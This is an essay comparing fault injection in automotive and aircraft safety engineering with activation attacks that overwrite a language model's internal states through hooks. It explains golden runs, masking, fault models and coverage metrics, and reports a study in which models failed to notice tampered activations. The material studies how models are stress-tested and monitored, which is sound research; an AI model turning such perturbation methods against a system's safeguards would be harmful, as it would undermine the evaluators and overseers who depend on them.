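# Fault injection in safety-critical engineering as a precedent for activation attacks on neural networks

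## What it means to corrupt an internal state

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately corrupting something inside it and observing how it responds. Engineers flip bits in the memory of a running processor, hold a signal at zero, or overwrite a variable in the middle of a calculation. The practice goes back to the 1970s, when the first experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards, and engineers now use it on the electronics of cars, aircraft and secure chips. AI researchers have recently begun to do something similar to neural networks. They change the numbers a network computes between input and output and observe what it does, and some of them cite safety engineering to justify the method.

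Engineers who inject faults and researchers who attack a neural network's activations both have trouble interpreting their results. If a tester corrupts a system's internal state and the system misbehaves, it is unclear what the test has shown, because no ordinary user will ever corrupt the state that way. If the system keeps working normally, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the tester may have corrupted something unimportant.

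### One wrong number in a speed limiter

Take a small program that stops a car from going faster than a limit the driver has chosen. It keeps the limit in one byte of memory, and many times a second it runs these lines:

```
speed = read_wheel_sensor()
if speed > limit:
    throttle = 0
else:
    throttle = pedal
```

The driver has set a limit of 130 km/h, which is stored in a byte as 10000010. If a fault flips the leftmost bit, the byte becomes 00000010, which is 2. On its next pass, the program calculates that a car travelling at 100 km/h is 98 km/h over the limit, and it closes the throttle.

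In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the usual reference for the vocabulary, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault is the cause, in this case the flipped bit. The error is the wrong internal state that results, the 2 where 130 should be. The failure occurs when the service that others receive becomes incorrect, in this case when the driver presses the pedal and gets no power.

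The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at either step. A fault can lie dormant. Suppose the programmer let drivers enter any limit, although a byte holds only 0 to 255. The mistake does no harm for years, until somebody enters 258, which wraps round to 2. An error can also have no effect, because the program overwrites it or because the car is parked and nothing depends on the limit. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system, sometimes because of redundancy that nobody designed.

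A cosmic ray and a programming mistake can produce exactly the same error, such as a wrong value in a byte, and an attacker with the right equipment might be able to produce it too. An engineer with a debugger can skip the fault and write the wrong value into the byte directly. The field also calls this fault injection. It is convenient, but the experiment shows only what happens once the value is wrong, not how it would become wrong or how often.

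As written, the program cannot detect the damage. A car maker would add a safety mechanism, a part that detects or controls faults. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, lists such mechanisms among the measures that achieve functional safety. Here the mechanism could be a second copy of the limit with every bit inverted, which the program compares with the first copy before each use. If the two disagree, the program needs to enter a safe state, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Being switched off can qualify. In the limiter's safe state, the pedal controls the throttle again and a warning lamp lights.

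Now the same corrupted byte can end in four ways:

- No effect, which engineers call masking. The car is standing still, or the program reloads the limit before the next comparison, and the throttle does what it would have done anyway.
- Detection. The two copies disagree, and the limiter switches itself off and lights the lamp.
- Silently wrong output. There is no second copy, the throttle closes at 100 km/h, and nothing in the car registers a problem.
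- A crash or a hang. The four lines above cannot crash on a 2. A version that used the limit to look up a row in a table starting at 30 km/h would read outside the table, and the processor might halt.

An injected error is most worrying when it silently produces wrong output. *FastFlip* (2024), a method for analysing injected errors, follows general usage in distinguishing this silent corruption from crashes, timeouts and detectable errors. A recovery mechanism can respond to those other outcomes, for example by restarting from a saved checkpoint, but it has nothing to act on when the corruption is silent. Detection does not guarantee recovery, however, and *CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has a separate class for errors that a system detects but cannot recover from.

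### Compared with what?

To sort a run into one of these classes, the tester has to know what would have happened without the fault. She first does a golden run, in which she runs the program without a fault and records the result. Some tools also use the length of this run. *ZOFI* (2019), a fault-injection tool, injects the fault at a random moment within that length, and *InjectV* (2026), a simulator for attacks on processors, derives its timeout from it. In *BitIR* (2026), Dunlavy, Papka and Lan repeated each fault-free run and checked that the outputs matched bit for bit before using them as a reference.

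Comparison with a golden run reveals differences, but some are harmless. Flipping one bit of the limiter's byte changes the limit from 130 to 131, 128, 134, 138, 146, 162, 194 or 2. If the driver is cruising at 100, only the change to 2 affects the car. If the driver has the pedal on the floor, the car accelerates to whatever the byte allows, so all eight flips change its speed, though a limit of 131 would hardly matter. The tester therefore needs a tolerance or, better, a definition of harm. In *InjectV*, an attack counts as a success only if it meets a security condition the user wrote beforehand.

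The golden run also contains any mistake in the design. Avižienis and colleagues take the expected results from a simulation or a reference system when testing for physical faults, but for design mistakes they generally have to use the specification. This works for a limiter, but much less well for a system that nobody has fully specified.

The BitIR experiments show how much a fault's outcome depends on the circumstances. Dunlavy and colleagues injected about 141,000 single-bit flips into eight benchmark programs and ran the same flips on graphics processors from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. Only 10.4% of the flips had the same outcome on all three. In an iterative equation solver, 84.6% of flips had no effect on the Intel machine, compared with 45.1% on the NVIDIA machine and 1.3% on the AMD machine. In a program that rotates a matrix, more than 90% of flips on Intel and AMD let the program finish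 normally but return a wrong answer, while on NVIDIA 36.9% caused it to fail openly. The experimenters did not determine whether a compiler had removed each fault or later arithmetic had absorbed it, so the results describe whole hardware and software stacks running particular programs. Even so, "85% of faults did nothing" is nearly meaningless unless the tester also specifies the faults, the system and the program it was running.

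That addition is called the fault model, a statement of which faults the tester injects, where, when, for how long, and why. For the limiter, the fault model might be that one bit flips in the byte that holds the limit, at a random moment of the drive, and stays flipped until the next write, because radiation does that to memory. Vinciguerra and colleagues built a tool that makes most of these choices explicit. The user selects a flipped bit or a bit stuck at 0 or 1, a register, cache or main memory, and a window of clock cycles. The tool keeps reapplying a stuck bit because it represents permanent damage. The user must still supply the reason for choosing those faults, and most disagreements about activations are about that reason.

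### Overwriting a language model in mid-run

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It first splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update for each token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

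The numbers in between are the activations. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and vectors of length $C$, the activations after one layer form a table of $T$ rows and $C$ columns, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes the standard way to read it. The researcher attaches a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever a given layer finishes, and the hook copies the layer's output. A hook can also hand back something different from what it received:

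$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \delta$$

Every later layer then computes from $h'$ exactly as it would have from $h$. This is the same kind of change as the debugger writing a 2 into the byte, except that it overwrites a few thousand numbers instead of one.

Corrupting an activation involves almost the same choices as specifying a fault model in engineering. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) stores activations from one run and writes them into another, one layer at a time. The hook acts only while the model processes the prompt, because otherwise it would write the prompt's activations into every generated token. This limits how long the fault lasts, much as an engineer chooses between a flipped bit and a stuck one. Researchers can also use a fault-free golden run for comparison if they remove randomness by making the model always take the top-scoring token. *Neural FOXP2* (2026)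 applies a strict version of this check. With all hooks attached and $\delta = 0$ everywhere, the model's scores must match the untouched model's within a fixed tolerance, or the run is void. The controls in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) include replacing an activation with itself and adding a random change of equal size, which helps to separate the effect of a particular change from the effect of any disturbance that large.

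Much of this work is unrelated to safety testing. *Lost in Reordering* (2026), for instance, tries to locate where a model's computation goes wrong when it answers an arithmetic question correctly but fails on a reordered version. It copies activations from the correct run into the failed run and checks whether the model then answers correctly. An attacker or a safety tester would use the same operation, so the technique alone doesn't determine what a result means.

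Masking happens in language models as well. Gemma-4-E4B-it, one of the models in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, has 42 layers, the last 18 of which reuse material from earlier ones. From layer 23 onward, later computation reads only the final token's state. Overwriting an earlier token's state there has no effect on the output, which a researcher could mistake for robustness. Models also sometimes compensate in one place for damage in another. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites this as a reason why a strong intervention can have a weak effect on the output.

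Altered activations, however, rarely cause a crash, because additions and multiplications work on almost any list of ordinary numbers. That makes detection more important, but the evidence so far that models can detect such changes themselves is poor. Ferrara altered the activations of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything about their own computation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007. Yet a simple classifier reading the same activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. The largest of the eight models had 15 billion parameters, and earlier experiments found that a larger model could sometimes report a concept planted in its activations, so the result may not hold for every model.

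Changing activations differs from changing the input or the weights. The input is the prompt, which any user can alter. The weights are the stored numbers, often billions of them, that fix how each layer computes, and a change to them persists in every later run. A change to the activations lasts only while the hook is in place. In the car, the input corresponds to the driver's setting, the weights to the program, and the activations to the byte in memory during one drive. The distinction between activations and weights is not entirely sharp, because adding the same $\delta$ at the same layer for every token of every run is arithmetically the same as adding a constant to that layer.

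Corrupting an internal state is harder to distinguish from changing the input, because a prompt also sets the activations. The difference is that a hook can write any values, including ones that no prompt can produce.

### Why an assessor wants more than tested inputs

People who must decide whether to trust a system usually work from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces the ISO 26262 version, which argues for functional safety using evidence from development activities. An assessor looks for holes in the argument, and ordinary testing leaves at least two.

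Corrupting an internal state can test the protection itself. In the limiter, the branch that handles two disagreeing copies never runs while the memory is healthy, so a test driver could cover a million kilometres without executing it. Testers have to make the copies disagree to see whether the branch works.

The other gap in testing is the inputs that nobody tried. With one byte for the speed and one for the limit, the limiter has 65,536 input combinations, and a tester could run them all in a morning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Avižienis and colleagues call exhaustive testing generally impractical, and add that most design faults left in large, complex software are triggered only by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A tester who corrupts the state directly doesn't have to search for such a combination,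 but does have to argue that the corrupted state matters.

Engineers and researchers justify corrupting an internal state in five ways. Car engineers, following their industry's standards, inject a fault to prove that a protection catches it and brings the car to a safe state. Builders of aircraft computers inject faults that physical processes can cause, so that the response in the laboratory indicates the response in flight. Software researchers corrupt program data at will to simulate the effects of undiscovered bugs. Evaluators of secure chips inject faults that a capable attacker could inject, to assess what the attacker would gain and how much effort the attack would take. Researchers on neural networks perturb activations to simulate the effects of undiscovered inputs. In latent adversarial training, they do this during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the perturbation.

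## Injecting faults to prove that a protection works, as car standards ask

Car engineers inject faults because ordinary driving never exercises the protection. Suppose the programmer of the speed limiter mistakenly wrote a check that compares the first copy of the limit with itself instead of with the second. The limiter would pass every test drive, but the lamp would stay dark if a bit flipped in one of the copies. An engineer who overwrote one copy with a debugger would find the mistake within minutes.

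According to Reyes (2012), in *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, the purpose of fault injection at the system level of the car-safety standard is to improve the test coverage of safety measures that normal operation never invokes. The tester has to check that the right routine runs and that the system returns to a safe state in time. For example, a limiter that detects a fault but takes ten seconds to hand back the throttle is too slow for a driver who is halfway through overtaking a lorry.

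The argument is strong partly because it relies on few assumptions. The tester doesn't need to know how often radiation flips a bit in this memory, or whether it ever will, because the check only needs to detect that two bytes disagree. If the lamp stays dark, the car maker has a defect to repair, however rare the fault is.

Passing a fault-injection test shows only that the mechanism catches the errors the tester injected, and somebody still has to argue that those are the errors that matter. Suppose the driver enters 258, and the program stores a 2 in one copy and its inverse in the other. The copies agree, so the check passes, and the throttle closes at 100 km/h. A tester who only corrupts one copy would never learn that the mechanism misses every mistake made before the copying.

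### How strongly the standard recommends it

Under ISO 26262, a team first lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause and writes a safety goal for each. *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262*, a presentation by Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan, engineers from NVIDIA and the chip-design software company Synopsys, gives the example that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. The team then rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D for the most dangerous hazards. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply.

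The first edition appeared in 2011. Reyes summarises what it contains on fault injection at three levels of development:

- Part 4, on whole systems, highly recommends it for ASIL C and D, to exercise safety measures that otherwise stay idle.
- Part 5, on hardware, recommends it for the highest levels wherever the design includes a hardware safety mechanism, to analyse how that mechanism responds to faults.
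- Part 6, on software, highly recommends it for ASIL C and D, again to test the safety mechanism. For tests of a single software unit, only ASIL D carries the stronger rating.

The first edition of ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at six stages, from testing single software units to integrating the whole vehicle, according to *Increasing Efficiency of ISO 26262 Verification and Validation by Combining Fault Injection* by Rana, Staron and colleagues. For hardware, an overview of the standard by Rich and colleagues, which cites a 2016 draft of the second edition, lists fault injection as recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for ASIL C and D.

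In 2018, the second edition of ISO 26262 added Part 11, a guide for semiconductors with its own clauses on fault injection. This part is only informative. It offers possible interpretations of the other parts, and a chip maker may defend different ones.

Even a "highly recommended" method in ISO 26262 isn't an absolute requirement. A team can use another method if it can justify the choice, although it would be hard to justify injecting no faults into an ASIL D brake controller. Citing the standard as a mandate for corrupting internal states therefore overstates it. The literature blurs the difference between recommending and requiring. *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* describes the standard as recommending fault injection, while *From Safety Analyses to Experimental Validation of Automotive Embedded Systems*, by the same group, describes it as requiring fault injection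 from the earliest phases of development.

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. *A Novel Approach for faster diagnostic coverage closure*, by Lenka, Kumar C and colleagues, treats diagnostic coverage as central to verification under both standards.

### What "arbitrary" permits

In the software part, the wording on unit tests comes closest to what AI researchers do. Embitel's *Fault Injection Testing of Safety Critical Automotive Software* quotes it as calling for the tester to inject arbitrary faults, for example by corrupting variables, mutating the code, or corrupting the values of CPU registers.

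In the limiter, corrupting a variable means writing a 2 over the limit. Mutating the code could mean changing `speed > limit` to `speed < limit`, so that the throttle closes whenever the car is below its limit. A register is a storage cell inside the processor that holds a value while the processor calculates with it. If the tester changes the register after the program has compared the two copies and loaded the limit, the program makes the wrong decision even though both copies in memory are correct. The second copy protects only against the corrupted variable. A tester who tries all three faults learns that the limiter needs another mechanism, perhaps an independent check on whether the throttle position makes sense at the current speed.

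The word "arbitrary" means that the tester doesn't have to show that the corrupted value could arise in a real car. This makes it the best precedent in the standard for a researcher who wants to overwrite a language model's activations with whatever numbers do the most damage.

But in Reyes's account, arbitrary faults are permitted in order to test a safety mechanism, and the engineers have already specified what counts as success for that mechanism, here that the lamp lights and the pedal works. Without a mechanism, if the tester corrupts the state and the system behaves oddly, the tester has no specification for judging whether that behavior is acceptable. Whether a language model has such a mechanism is a separate question.

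Engineers also mutate code to check their tests, which is easy to confuse with checking a safety mechanism. In this method, called mutation testing, an engineer plants an artificial bug and runs the existing tests. Rich and colleagues give examples such as replacing an OR with an AND or forcing a program always to take one branch. If every test still passes, the tests are inadequate, and the engineer repairs them. Rana and colleagues, who worked with Volvo, point out that ISO 26262 makes no recommendation about mutation testing, and they propose combining it with fault injection. The same altered line of code can reveal a weakness in the safety mechanism or in the test suite, so the engineer has to decide in advance which one to test.

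The standard leaves most of the fault model to the user. *Automating Fault Test Cases Generation and Execution for Automotive Safety Validation* (2024) notes that it doesn't specify where or when to inject faults. AUTOSAR, the software architecture that much of the car industry shares, has the same gap. *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR*, by Piper, Winter and colleagues, found only a list of effects, such as deadlocks and blocked execution, for the mechanism that monitors the timing of programs. A tester can use that list to work out roughly what to inject, but not where or when.

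Engineers fill the gap in different ways. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application* derives its tests from safety analyses that the team has to do anyway, such as fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Its test case was an ASIL B program that manages a car's front lights and shares a computer with a program nobody trusts. The automated method from 2024 instead uses a language model, BERT, to work out the fault's location and conditions from the written safety requirements. It then corrupts the chosen signal with a simple formula:

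$$f(t) = d \cdot h(t) + O$$

Here $h(t)$ is the healthy signal, $d$ a gain and $O$ an offset. With $d = 0$, the signal is stuck at $O$. With $d = 1$, the formula has the same form as adding a vector $\delta$ to a language model's activations. The car engineer, however, shifts a single signal, such as a wheel sensor reading, and knows what it means in kilometres per hour.

### A monitor switched off and on

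The experiments by Piper and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and General Motors are a good example of how to test a protection. Their system was a small adaptive cruise control with six tasks sharing a processor. When two tasks are ready to run at once, the one with the higher priority goes first, so a stuck task can keep every lower-priority task from running. AUTOSAR protects against this with a monitor that gives each task a time budget and raises an error when the task exceeds it.

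The team ran the same 45-second drive three ways. The first was the golden run. In the second, they disabled the monitor's response and, after 20 seconds, sent the task that handles the accelerator pedal into an endless loop. The steering signal went wrong at once, the propulsion signal at 30 seconds and the braking signal at 37. The fault spread to steering and braking because both depended on a lower-priority task, which no longer got any processor time.

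In the third run, the monitor was active and killed the stuck task in every cycle. This kept the fault from affecting the steering and braking signals, which matched the golden run. The propulsion signal was still wrong, because the fault was permanent and the task got stuck again each time it started.

The run with the monitor disabled shows whether the monitor made the difference. If the team had compared only the golden run with the protected run, they would have seen healthy steering and credited the monitor, although the steering might have survived the fault without it. Masking and protection look the same from outside, so the tester must be able to switch the protection off to tell them apart.

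A second set of experiments found a bug. AUTOSAR also limits how long a task may hold a shared resource, and the commercial product under test used a single timer for both limits. After reading the source code, the team suspected problems whenever the timer switched from one limit to the other. They injected an endless loop while a task held a resource, and at the same time wrote a series of limits directly into the monitor's data. The configuration tool prohibits some of these values, so no properly configured car would contain them.

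The monitor detected every error at the right moment. It should have attributed about half of them to the task's total running time and half to the resource, but it attributed all of them to the resource. The software chooses its response by error type, so a wrong label can trigger the wrong response.

The testers had exposed the fault by writing forbidden values into memory, so the team traced its cause to see whether it could occur without them. The label was wrong whenever a task overran while holding a resource and had less running time left than resource time, which could also happen under permitted settings. The vendor reproduced the bug and fixed it. The forbidden values had helped to find the defect, but the team needed the further analysis to show that it concerned real cars. Researchers who corrupt activations often stop before doing such an analysis.

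This took about 200 experiments, while large studies run hundreds of thousands. The number is little evidence of how productive fault injection usually is, because it comes from a single product and a bug the testers were already looking for. In a doctoral thesis on automating such work, Kaja describes the process as often laborious and error-prone.

Piper and colleagues insisted on real hardware because simulators poorly represent the timing they were testing. Reyes argues for simulation because a virtual model of the controller lets the tester see and change everything inside it, and the tests can run unattended whenever the software changes. Extra software can also inject faults on the real machine, but according to *Efficient Fault Injection Methods for Safety Software Testing Based on Virtual Prototypes*, such methods interfere with the program under test. A tester of language models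 avoids most of this trade-off because a hook gives complete access to the real system and its delays rarely matter.

### A fault campaign on a chip

Hardware engineers need a figure for how much the protection catches, as well as a demonstration that it can work. Rich and colleagues describe how engineers get this figure. The example here will be a queue, which is a small memory that stores data and passes it on in order of arrival.

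The engineers first list on paper how each block of the chip can fail, the effect of each failure, and the mechanism that guards against it. If the queue's "full" signal fails to appear, new data overwrites old data, and a duplicate set of pointers to the read and write positions guards against that. If a fault corrupts the stored data, the chip can reconstruct the damaged value using an error-correcting code, a few extra bits stored for this purpose. The engineers then estimate each mechanism's coverage. Verification Academy's *Formal Techniques for Optimizing ISO 26262 Fault Analysis* describes fault injection as crucial for measuring and verifying these assumptions.

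Engineers next draw up the fault list, which names the places in the design where a random fault could occur. ISO accepts that nobody can evaluate every possible physical fault individually, so engineers work with abstractions such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. How detailed the simulation must be depends on the fault. NVIDIA's engineers simulate permanent faults on the full network of logic gates, but they can simulate momentary bit flips on either that network or a more abstract description of the circuit.

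The engineers then choose observation points, usually at the boundary of the block, where they check whether the fault has changed anything, and diagnostic points, such as an alarm pin, where they check whether the mechanism has detected it. They also choose a workload, because a fault in the queue's "full" signal does nothing until the queue fills up. A workload that follows normal use may leave parts of the block idle, so they can also use exhaustive workloads that drive every signal both high and low.

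A simulator runs the fault-free chip alongside thousands of faulty versions and compares them. A fault that changes the output is dangerous, and it counts as detected if it also raises the alarm. The engineers are looking for dangerous faults that raise no alarm.

Many faults have no visible effect. Such a fault may be harmless, for instance because it sits in logic that the safety function never uses, or it may be dangerous but never activated by the workload. Rich and colleagues therefore class it as *assumed dangerous*. To remove that label, engineers can use formal tools, which analyse the circuit mathematically and can prove that no input could activate the fault or that its effect could never reach an observation point. If the tools cannot prove either, the engineers look for a better workload.

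The same rule would suit a language model that behaves normally after a researcher alters its activations, because the model may not have used the altered values, as in Gemma's later layers. Researchers can adopt the rule, but they will clear far fewer cases by proof because the formal tools have no real counterpart for large language models.

The chip engineers don't always simulate every fault on the list. A sample of 5 to 10% may be enough for a well-known mechanism, such as a second processor that repeats every step of the first, but a mechanism they designed themselves can require testing the whole list.

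### From coverage to an ASIL target

The campaign's results feed into figures that the standard compares with targets. Failure rates come in FIT, short for failures in time, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Rich and colleagues list these targets:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
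| Rate of random hardware failures that violate a safety goal | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can violate a safety goal on their own, either because no mechanism guards against them or because the mechanism misses them. If $\lambda$ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware and $\lambda_u$ the part of it due to such faults, then

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_u}{\lambda}$$

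If an element has a failure rate of 100 FIT and each failure would be dangerous if nothing caught it, a mechanism with 99% diagnostic coverage leaves 1 FIT uncaught. The metric is then $1 - 1/100$, or 99%, which just meets the target for ASIL D. *Formal Fault Propagation Analysis that Scales* expresses the same target as a limit on single-point faults, which engineers might have to show make up less than 1% of the total.

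An element with a rate of 1,000 FIT and the same mechanism also scores 99%, but it leaves 10 FIT uncaught, which is the whole ASIL D allowance in the table's last row. The percentage only measures how good the protection is, so the uncaught rate is needed to measure how often people will be in danger despite it.

The latent fault metric covers damage that is harmless until a second fault occurs. For example, a memory bit may fail permanently while the error-correcting code repairs its value on every read without turning on a warning light. The car may then drive normally for months, until the correcting circuit fails too. Engineers therefore also inject faults into the protection itself and check whether the chip's self-test detects them.

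All these percentages depend on how the engineers weight the faults. ISO illustrates this with a failure mode that has two causes, stuck wires and short circuits, and a mechanism that covers only stuck wires. If stuck wires cause 80% of the failures and the mechanism catches 99% of those, the engineers may claim 79.2% coverage, although they would have measured 99% if they had injected only stuck-wire faults.

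A simplified worksheet for a memory controller in the slides of Rich and colleagues shows how much the overall coverage can depend on the assumed distribution of the failure rate. The controller fails in four ways. Selecting the wrong port accounts for 8.3% of the failure rate, and the mechanism for it has an estimated coverage of 60%. The other three account for the rest, at 99% coverage. The weighted total is 95.8%, enough for ASIL B but not for C. Where data are lacking, ISO lets engineers spread the failure rate evenly over the failure modes. At 25% each, the same mechanisms would score just over 89%, too low even for ASIL B. ISO also asks for an analysis of how sensitive the results are to the distribution.

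The surrounding system can also raise or lower the coverage. Chip makers often design for a car they have never seen, so they publish assumptions about how customers will use the chip. In one of ISO's examples, an analogue-to-digital converter has no protection of its own and zero coverage until the car's software checks its readings for consistency. In another, the chip maker assumes that a piece of software will handle every memory correction, but the car maker leaves that software out to save time, so the assumption behind the chip's analysis no longer holds.

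According to Verification Academy, engineers have to re-evaluate a component's safety concept if a metric misses its target. A failed test of a language model doesn't require any particular response unless the developer has committed to one.

### What the figures take for granted

NVIDIA's engineers found that colleagues had to think differently for this work. In ordinary verification they assume that the design contains bugs and try to expose them, whereas in a campaign to measure coverage they assume that the design is functionally correct and measure how well the safety mechanism handles hardware faults. Piper and colleagues show that fault injection can also find design bugs, but the percentages in the table don't measure such bugs.

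This limits how useful the hardware metrics are to anyone who builds with neural networks. In Part 11, ISO covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of the electronics. If a flipped bit in the chip makes a network miss a pedestrian in a camera image, the campaign described above applies unchanged. But the network can also miss a pedestrian when every bit is exactly as training left it, and then nothing in the hardware has malfunctioned. One could call this miss a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in the design, and functional safety does cover systematic faults. But a systematic fault has no rate in FIT, because it occurs every time the triggering image does, and nobody knows how many such images there are.

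Researchers who attack activations are nearly always worried about that second case, in which the chips work but the model misbehaves because of what it learned. They can borrow the argument about idle protections and the habit of treating a silent result as unproven. But the percentage of perturbations a model survives is not diagnostic coverage, because the perturbations have no associated failure rate.

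## Injecting faults that physics can cause, as aircraft computers are tested

An injected fault has a failure rate if it copies something that happens to real hardware, and builders of aircraft computers depend on this. They inject faults that a worn-out part, a lightning strike or a stray particle can cause in the electronics, and try to show that the redundant parts of the system contain the damage. If an injected fault resembles one that occurs in flight, the computer should respond to both in the same way.

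Engineers do this because they need to estimate how likely a dangerous failure is. Under European guidance, a failure classed as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, may occur at most about once in ten million flight hours, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators. Nobody can fly a new computer for that long before selling it, so engineers calculate the failure rate from how often parts fail and how often the system mishandles those failures. Fault injection can supply the second of these numbers.

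### Forcing the pins of a fault-tolerant computer

In the 1980s, researchers working for NASA injected faults into the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), an experimental flight computer that ran each calculation on three processors and took a majority vote of the results. When one processor's result differed from the others, circuits recorded the mismatch, and software used these records to find the faulty unit and take it out of service.

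The testers picked one replaceable unit and forced the signals on individual chip pins. They injected 21,055 faults, according to *Development and evaluation of a Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) computer*, and timed how long FTMP took to detect each fault, isolate it and recover.

The times matter because a voting computer is vulnerable until it has removed the faulty unit. Suppose each of the three processors fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and removal takes $\tau$ hours. A first failure comes along at a rate of $3\lambda$, and the chance that one of the other two processors fails before the removal is about $2\lambda\tau$. Double failures therefore occur at a rate of about

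$$3\lambda \cdot 2\lambda\tau = 6\lambda^2\tau$$

If each processor fails once in 10,000 hours and removing a failed one takes a minute, a double failure occurs once in a billion hours. If removal takes an hour, a double failure occurs once in about 17 million hours. Engineers can get the failure rate $\lambda$ from service records, but they need an experiment to find the removal time $\tau$.

*Characterization of Fault Recovery through Fault Injection on FTMP* (Finelli, 1987) describes further experiments in which Finelli held pins at 0 or 1, or inverted their signals. He concentrated on detection time because it accounted for most of the variation in total recovery time. He also checked the usual assumptions about how recovery times are distributed, because an average of one second is much less reassuring if a few faults take an hour.

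Fault injection also exposed a weakness in FTMP's protection. In experiments at NASA's AIRLAB, about once in every 500 faults, the fault-handling software disabled a healthy unit because the faulty one had made it look like the source of the errors. The experimenters traced this partly to how the detection circuits and the software fitted together. A test with only 50 faults would have had about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the problem.

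Forcing pins is slow, so researchers also tried changing FTMP's data or program through software. *Software-implemented fault insertion* reports no correlation between the detection times from the two methods. A fault on a pin can't be detected until it produces an error, which may take a while, whereas the software inserted the error directly and triggered the detection mechanism immediately. The experiment could still show how FTMP handled an error once it existed, but it couldn't supply the $\tau$ that the reliability calculation needs, at least not for hardware faults. A hook that overwrites a language model's activations also inserts an error directly, without the fault that would cause it.

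Injecting faults at a chip's pins also became less useful as chips grew. A stuck pin on an early chip with a handful of logic gates closely resembled a stuck gate. Once chips had thousands of gates, most of the places where a fault could start were far from any pin, so researchers at NASA had to check whether stuck pins still produced the same errors as internal faults.

### Particle beams and simulated bit flips

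Cosmic rays create fast neutrons when they hit the atmosphere, and many of these neutrons are present at cruising altitude. A neutron that strikes a chip can cause a fault even if no part is defective, by releasing enough charge to flip a stored bit. The strike doesn't damage the chip. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or a multiple-bit upset if one particle flips several bits. The broader term "single-event effect" also covers other disturbances.

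Engineers can reproduce this by running the computer in a beam of neutrons, so that a short test gives it as many hits as years of flying. In 2005, Northrop Grumman tested the LTN-101 this way. The unit measures an aircraft's speed, altitude and movement for other computers to use. The software in an older version became corrupted after about a minute, and the testers calculated that this meant one failure per 30,300 hours of flight. A newer version with error correction kept shutting down, at a calculated rate of once per 6,200 hours. The first figure comes from one run and the second from four, and they count different kinds of failure, so they are little evidence that error correction made the unit worse.

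Some evidence suggested that the beam produced realistic failures. In service, the unit's self-test sometimes found that the software in working memory no longer matched the stored original. The manufacturer knew of about 100 such events since 2000, and the ATSB notes that similar errors occurred during the beam tests.

A particle beam strikes every part of a chip, including parts the testers forgot about, but they can't aim it at a particular bit or easily repeat a failure to find its cause. They may also never see rare failures, because common ones keep stopping the test. With simulated bit flips, the tester chooses the bit and the moment, can repeat the run exactly, and can follow the error through the program, but doesn't learn how often a particle would flip that bit.

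Engineers can combine the two. If $\phi$ is the number of neutrons per square centimetre per hour, $\sigma$ the chip's sensitivity as measured in a beam, and $p$ the share of simulated flips that end in a dangerous failure, the rate of dangerous failures is roughly

$$\phi \cdot \sigma \cdot p$$

The ATSB estimated that a flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour would cause one effect every 75,000 operating hours in a device like the LTN-101's working memory, or one in about 17 years of flying for a typical A330. This implies a cross-section $\sigma$ of about $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$ square centimetres. If one in a thousand simulated flips caused a dangerous failure, such a failure would occur about once in 75 million operating hours.

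That figure is less precise than it looks. An expert told the ATSB that the sensitivity of nominally identical components can vary up to threefold within a batch and up to tenfold between batches. The testers also get the right $p$ only if their simulated flips include the ones that matter.

### What the certification documents ask for

According to the ATSB, the main certification documents set goals that fault injection can help developers meet, but leave the choice of faults to the developers. DO-178B, the software guidance from 1992, comes closest to requiring fault injection. It includes robustness tests, which show how software responds to abnormal inputs and conditions. Under this guidance, developers should work out how incoming data can go wrong, especially complex digital data from another system, but the document doesn't specify which kinds of wrong data to consider. A revision,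 DO-178C, was about to appear when the ATSB reported in 2011.

DO-254, issued in 2000, is meant to provide assurance that electronic hardware safely performs its intended function in its specified environments. For a computer that operates at 37,000 feet, the environment includes neutrons, so a neutron beam test would be relevant evidence.

Neither document treats testing as sufficient. According to ARP4754, the industry's guidance for complex aircraft systems, no practical set of tests can conclusively show that no development errors remain in such a system. Developers therefore also have to follow a planned process of reviews, analyses and checks on their own assumptions. The process includes a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure.

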